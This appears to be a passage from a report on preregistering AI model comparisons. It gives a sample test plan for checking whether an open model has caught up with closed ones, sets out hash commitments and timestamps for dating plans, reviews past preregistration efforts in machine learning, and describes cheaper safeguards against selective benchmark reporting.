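The margin depends on the model's intended use. Testing an older closed model as well helps show whether the margin is too wide. If the older model scores almost as well as the current leader, a near-tie between the open model and the leader is weak evidence that the open model has caught up.

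Failed runs need a rule written in advance because testers could otherwise choose which failures to excuse. CAISI left ARC-AGI-2 out of a cost comparison after technical problems with one rival's run. That was reasonable, but an advance rule would have shown that the result played no part in the decision. Dropping failed tasks can raise the score of a model that fails on hard ones, while counting them all as wrong penalizes a model for its host's technical problems. A compromise is to rerun a task only when the logs show a technical fault.

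### A sample plan

The following plan tests a broad claim about the next leading open model. The numbers are illustrative.

| Item | Rule |
|---|---|
| Claim | The open model is less than 4 points behind the best public closed model, on average across the pool |
| Open model | The first one released after registration that beats every earlier open model on a named index |
| Rival | The public closed model with the highest score on that index at noon the day before the open weights come out |
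| Domains | Coding; office work; science; mathematics and abstract reasoning; images and long documents |
| Pool | Nine tests per domain, seven public and two private, each with at least 200 tasks and no public model above 90% |
| Draw | A lottery result puts each domain's nine tests in order, and the first three enter the suite, with 200 randomly chosen tasks from each |
| Weights | 20% per domain, divided equally among its three tests |
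| Conditions | Same scaffold and token budget for both models, highest effort setting, one scored attempt per task |
| Technical faults | Up to two reruns, after which the task counts as unsolved |
| Badly affected tests | If more than 5% of tasks still have faults for either model, the next test in the drawn order replaces the test |
| Primary analysis | One-sided test at the 5% level that the open model is less than 4 points behind |
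| Secondary analysis | Five separate domain comparisons with Holm's correction |
| Suite check | Inconclusive if the rival leads a year-old closed model by less than 8 points, or if more than three tests need replacing |
| Publication | All scores, logs of faults and deviations within 30 days |
| Expiry | Six months after registration |

A model that runs out of tokens fails the task and gets no rerun. If safety filters send some of a closed model's tasks to a weaker model, the main result scores the answers a customer would receive, and a second result excludes those tasks for both the open and closed models.

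In the primary analysis, the claim can pass, fail or be inconclusive. Suppose the standard error of the average difference is 1.5 points. With 15 tests in five domains, the tester multiplies it by about 1.81 to get a margin of error of 2.7 points. If the open model is 1 point behind, the data rule out a deficit of more than 3.7 points and the claim passes. If it is 2 points behind, the deficit could be as large as 4.7 points and the result is inconclusive. If it is 7.5 points behind, the deficit is at least 4.8 points and the claim fails.

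The tester should also calculate beforehand how often two equal models would pass. The following estimates assume that both models solve about 70% of the tasks, that their results on single tasks correlate at 0.5, and that the true gap varies between tests in a domain with a standard deviation of 6 points:

| Suite | What the result covers | Standard error | Chance that equal models pass |
|---|---|---|---|
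| 15 drawn tests, 200 tasks each | The pool of 45 | 1.5 points | 79% |
| 15 drawn tests, 100 tasks each | The pool of 45 | 1.7 points | 69% |
| 30 drawn tests, 100 tasks each | The pool of 45 | 1.0 points | 98% |
| 15 fixed tests, 200 tasks each | Those 15 tests only | 0.8 points | over 99% |

Halving the number of tasks per test reduces precision only a little, because most of the uncertainty comes from which tests the lottery selects. A tester with a fixed budget should prefer many tests with fewer tasks, until setting up another test costs more than it is worth. The fixed suite gives a more precise result and could use a margin of about 2 points, but the result doesn't extend to other tests.

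Cost is a serious objection to any of these designs. Artificial Analysis measured roughly $10 per task for Claude Opus 5.5 at its highest effort. At that rate, running 3,000 tasks on the closed rival alone would cost about $30,000. Running the open model and the year-old model and paying staff would add to that. A government or a large buyer can afford this for a few releases a year, but most researchers would need to cover fewer domains or use fewer tasks.

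### Dating a public or secret plan

Publishing the full plan on a registry is the simplest way to date it and lets other people criticize it before any money is spent. If a developer could use the plan to prepare, it makes sense to keep it secret. The tester can still date it with a cryptographic hash, a short string that a standard program calculates from a file and that changes completely if the file changes at all. The tester publishes the hash before the runs and the file afterward, and anyone can check that the two match.

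Cryptographers call this a commitment. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) lists two requirements for one. The published string must reveal nothing about the contents, and nobody may be able to claim later that it came from different contents. A plain hash can fail to keep the contents secret, because a rival who guesses the likely wording can hash each guess and compare. *Robust GNN Watermarking via Implicit Perception of Topological Invariants* (2025), which is about proving who owns a model, recommends adding a long random number to the file to make guessing impractical.

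A hash also doesn't show when a plan was written. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) says its plan was frozen at 09:16:03 UTC on 26 October 2026, but acknowledges that only the researchers' private repository records that time. A reader can confirm that the plan matches the hash but has to trust the researchers about when they wrote it. An independent timestamp service or a public registry solves this problem.

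Even an independent timestamp doesn't show when the runs took place. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) lists the date each plan was frozen beside the date the earliest run began. This is good practice, but readers still have to trust the second date. A model's public release date is better evidence, since outsiders can't have tested the model earlier.

Someone could also register several secret plans and reveal only the one that worked. If a model has a 5% chance of wrongly passing each of ten independent plans, it has about a 40% chance of passing at least one. Registries offer partial protection. One flags and blocks near-duplicates, and another makes every plan public after a set period (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026, *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*). A tester can also promise to reveal the plan behind every hash by a stated date.

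Once the plan is frozen, corrections should go in a separate file. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* follows this rule so strictly that two of its frozen plans still open with the words "Draft, not frozen", because removing them would have changed the hash. It also labels any analysis added later. Changing the plan can be sensible, for example to replace a test whose answer key turns out to be wrong, but the tester should publish the result with and without the change.

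### Who registers and who runs the tests

A developer can register a plan long before launch, but outsiders can't tell whether the developer had already scored the model in private. An outside tester who registers before the release and has had no early access doesn't raise that doubt. The tester can register without knowing which model will come next.

Thomas and colleagues tested this approach on a related problem. Researchers increasingly use language models to label data, and they can adjust the prompt or settings until the labels support the conclusion they want. Under the proposed protocol, researchers register the whole procedure and a rule for which models are eligible, then run the procedure on the first eligible model released afterward. The rule has to be precise enough for a stranger to decide whether a new model qualifies.

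The experiment tested 20 models with 11 combinations of prompt and settings on two tasks with no real effect to find: spotting AI-written text in peer reviews from 2020, and judging whether people ate less on the second of two ordinary days. When a combination produced a false effect on one model, it did not produce one on the next model in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the food diaries. In the preregistered part of the experiment, six of seven false effects disappeared.

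In the full tables for the food-diary task, 24% of all valid combinations gave a false effect, and 27% of those that gave one on one model also did so on the next. Searching for a combination that gave a false effect therefore provided almost no advantage once the model changed. In the review task the figures were 12% and 26%, so part of the advantage remained. Preregistering for an unreleased model weakens the effect of tuning but doesn't eliminate it.

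The median wait for the next eligible model was about ten days. The wait for a new leading open model would be longer, since Moonshot AI's last three major releases came about three months apart. Waiting for a new model without registering a plan would not give the same protection, because the researcher could search again. Four of the six models released after registration still had at least one combination that produced a false effect.

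Someone who sells neither model, such as a government institute or an independent laboratory, should run the private tests. Because a closed model's developer receives the questions, the tester needs an agreement that the developer will not keep them, and should retire the questions after a few uses.

Outsiders can't check a private test directly, and *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) points out that closed evaluations depend on the continued goodwill of their owners. The owner can still allow some checking by publishing a hash of the questions before the test, letting a second laboratory repeat part of it, and releasing the questions once they are retired. The release would expose bad questions and wrong answer keys, though only after people had used the result.

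A developer can ignore an outsider's preregistered plan and promote its own results table. This matters less for open models, because anyone with enough hardware can run the plan without permission once the weights are released. Developers of closed models can more easily obstruct a test by restricting access or changing the service. Buyers and governments could refuse to rely on parity claims made without a registered test, but clinical trial registries show that such rules need someone to enforce them.

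### What machine learning has tried

The best-known experiment with preregistration in machine learning was a workshop at NeurIPS in December 2020. In *The pre-registration experiment*, Bertinetto, Henriques and colleagues (2020) argued that the field rewarded researchers for beating the best existing score and left negative results unpublished. The workshop's reviewers judged proposals that contained no experimental results, and researchers ran the experiments after acceptance. The proceedings, *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning*, contain 23 completed papers.

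The workshop returned in 2021 with ten accepted proposals, according to its website, *Pre-registration in a nutshell*. It was the third edition, counting an earlier trial in computer vision. These projects show that researchers can preregister their work, but most studied new methods, not claims about released models. *Reproducibility* (2025) noted that AI research venues did not require preregistration. Researchers in other fields generally recommended it, though some found that it added stress and lengthened projects.

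Hofman and colleagues watched six doctoral students use their two-stage preregistration form while predicting depression in teenagers from survey answers. Several had trouble committing to exact choices. One came to prefer a different way of filling in missing data but kept to the registered one. When the researchers asked what the students would do after a disappointing test score, half described steps that reused the test data and could have made the final score too high. The study was small and had no comparison group, but it shows that careful people can follow a plan while misunderstanding its purpose.

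Later proposals deal more directly with AI models. Vaccaro shows why they might be needed with a simulation of anchoring, the tendency to be swayed by an irrelevant number. Across 2,430 reasonable combinations of model, prompt and analysis, the measured effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues set out a full procedure for AI evaluations, with registration after the planning stage. They list selective benchmarks and favorable comparisons among the problems the procedure should prevent.

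Some researchers have also preregistered comparisons of current models. Zhang preregistered a test in which Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had to work out the laws of three imaginary or outdated versions of physics. Together, the models passed 6 of 15 runs in each of the two simpler versions and none of 15 in the hardest. With so few runs per model, the test is better evidence of which versions were difficult than of which model was best. Starace's comparison of scaffolds also had a published plan. Both studies used only closed models, so neither tested a claim that open models had caught up. CAISI came closer to a preregistered test of that claim by committing to an evaluation suite in advance, but it had no public plan.

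Demand for dated plans still seems low. *PRML*, a project that combines hashes of evaluation plans with independent timestamps, describes adoption of such tools as close to zero. Its developer read 29 published case studies from a Singapore testing program that asks participants to publish their pass thresholds, and could work out the rule for passing in only three. The project was seeking funding, so it had a reason to emphasize the gap. It also reports an assurance firm's objection that the firm's managed assessment plan already fixes the criteria before testing. That may be enough for the firm's clients, but outsiders could check it only if the firm published a dated copy.

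None of this work shows that preregistration makes comparisons between AI models more accurate. Vaccaro cites evidence that preregistered studies of people tend to report smaller effects and more null results. Less selective reporting would produce that pattern, but as with the heart trials, there could be other causes. A plan also can't make a bad test valid, as one of Hofman's co-authors points out in *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling*.

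### Cheaper safeguards

A developer that doesn't want to register a plan can still list every test it ran. This takes almost no extra work, because the scores already exist, and it gives readers the number of tests, which they need to correct for multiple comparisons. The table of registered experiments in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) is a good model, because it includes a null result, an experiment that never ran and another whose results the draft leaves out. Such a list depends on the developer's honesty, however, and Carro and colleagues found that leading developers disclosed very little in recent reports about whether they had run other tests.

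Evaluators can show the result under every reasonable suite without running new tests. For example, CAISI reports scores for DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on nine tests. There are 126 ways to choose five of those tests, and V4 Pro has the higher average in only five of them. If a suite must contain one test from each of CAISI's five domains, there are 12 possible suites, and V4 Pro trails in all of them, by 5.8 to 9.4 points.

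The method's weakness is that someone must decide what counts as "reasonable". CAISI's nine tests are themselves a selection, and trying every combination of them can't reveal what other tests would show. Thomas and colleagues add that researchers can choose which robustness checks to run and report, just as they can choose the main result. The method works best on a pool of tests that someone else defined. Researchers can also use it before writing a full plan, to find which choices affect the answer and so must be settled in advance.

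Independent reruns catch different faults, such as unusual settings and plain mistakes, but they are still rare. *Evaluation Cards* found that 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs in its collection had scores from only one party. Where several organizations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases. Many of these differences probably come from settings, which are hard to check because 96.5% of the results lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test.

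More outside evaluators may soon be available. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) gives them guidance and expects new evaluators to start with existing automated tests. If new evaluators repeat only the tests in a developer's table, they will reproduce the developer's selection, so they should also run the tests that rivals reported and the developer left out.
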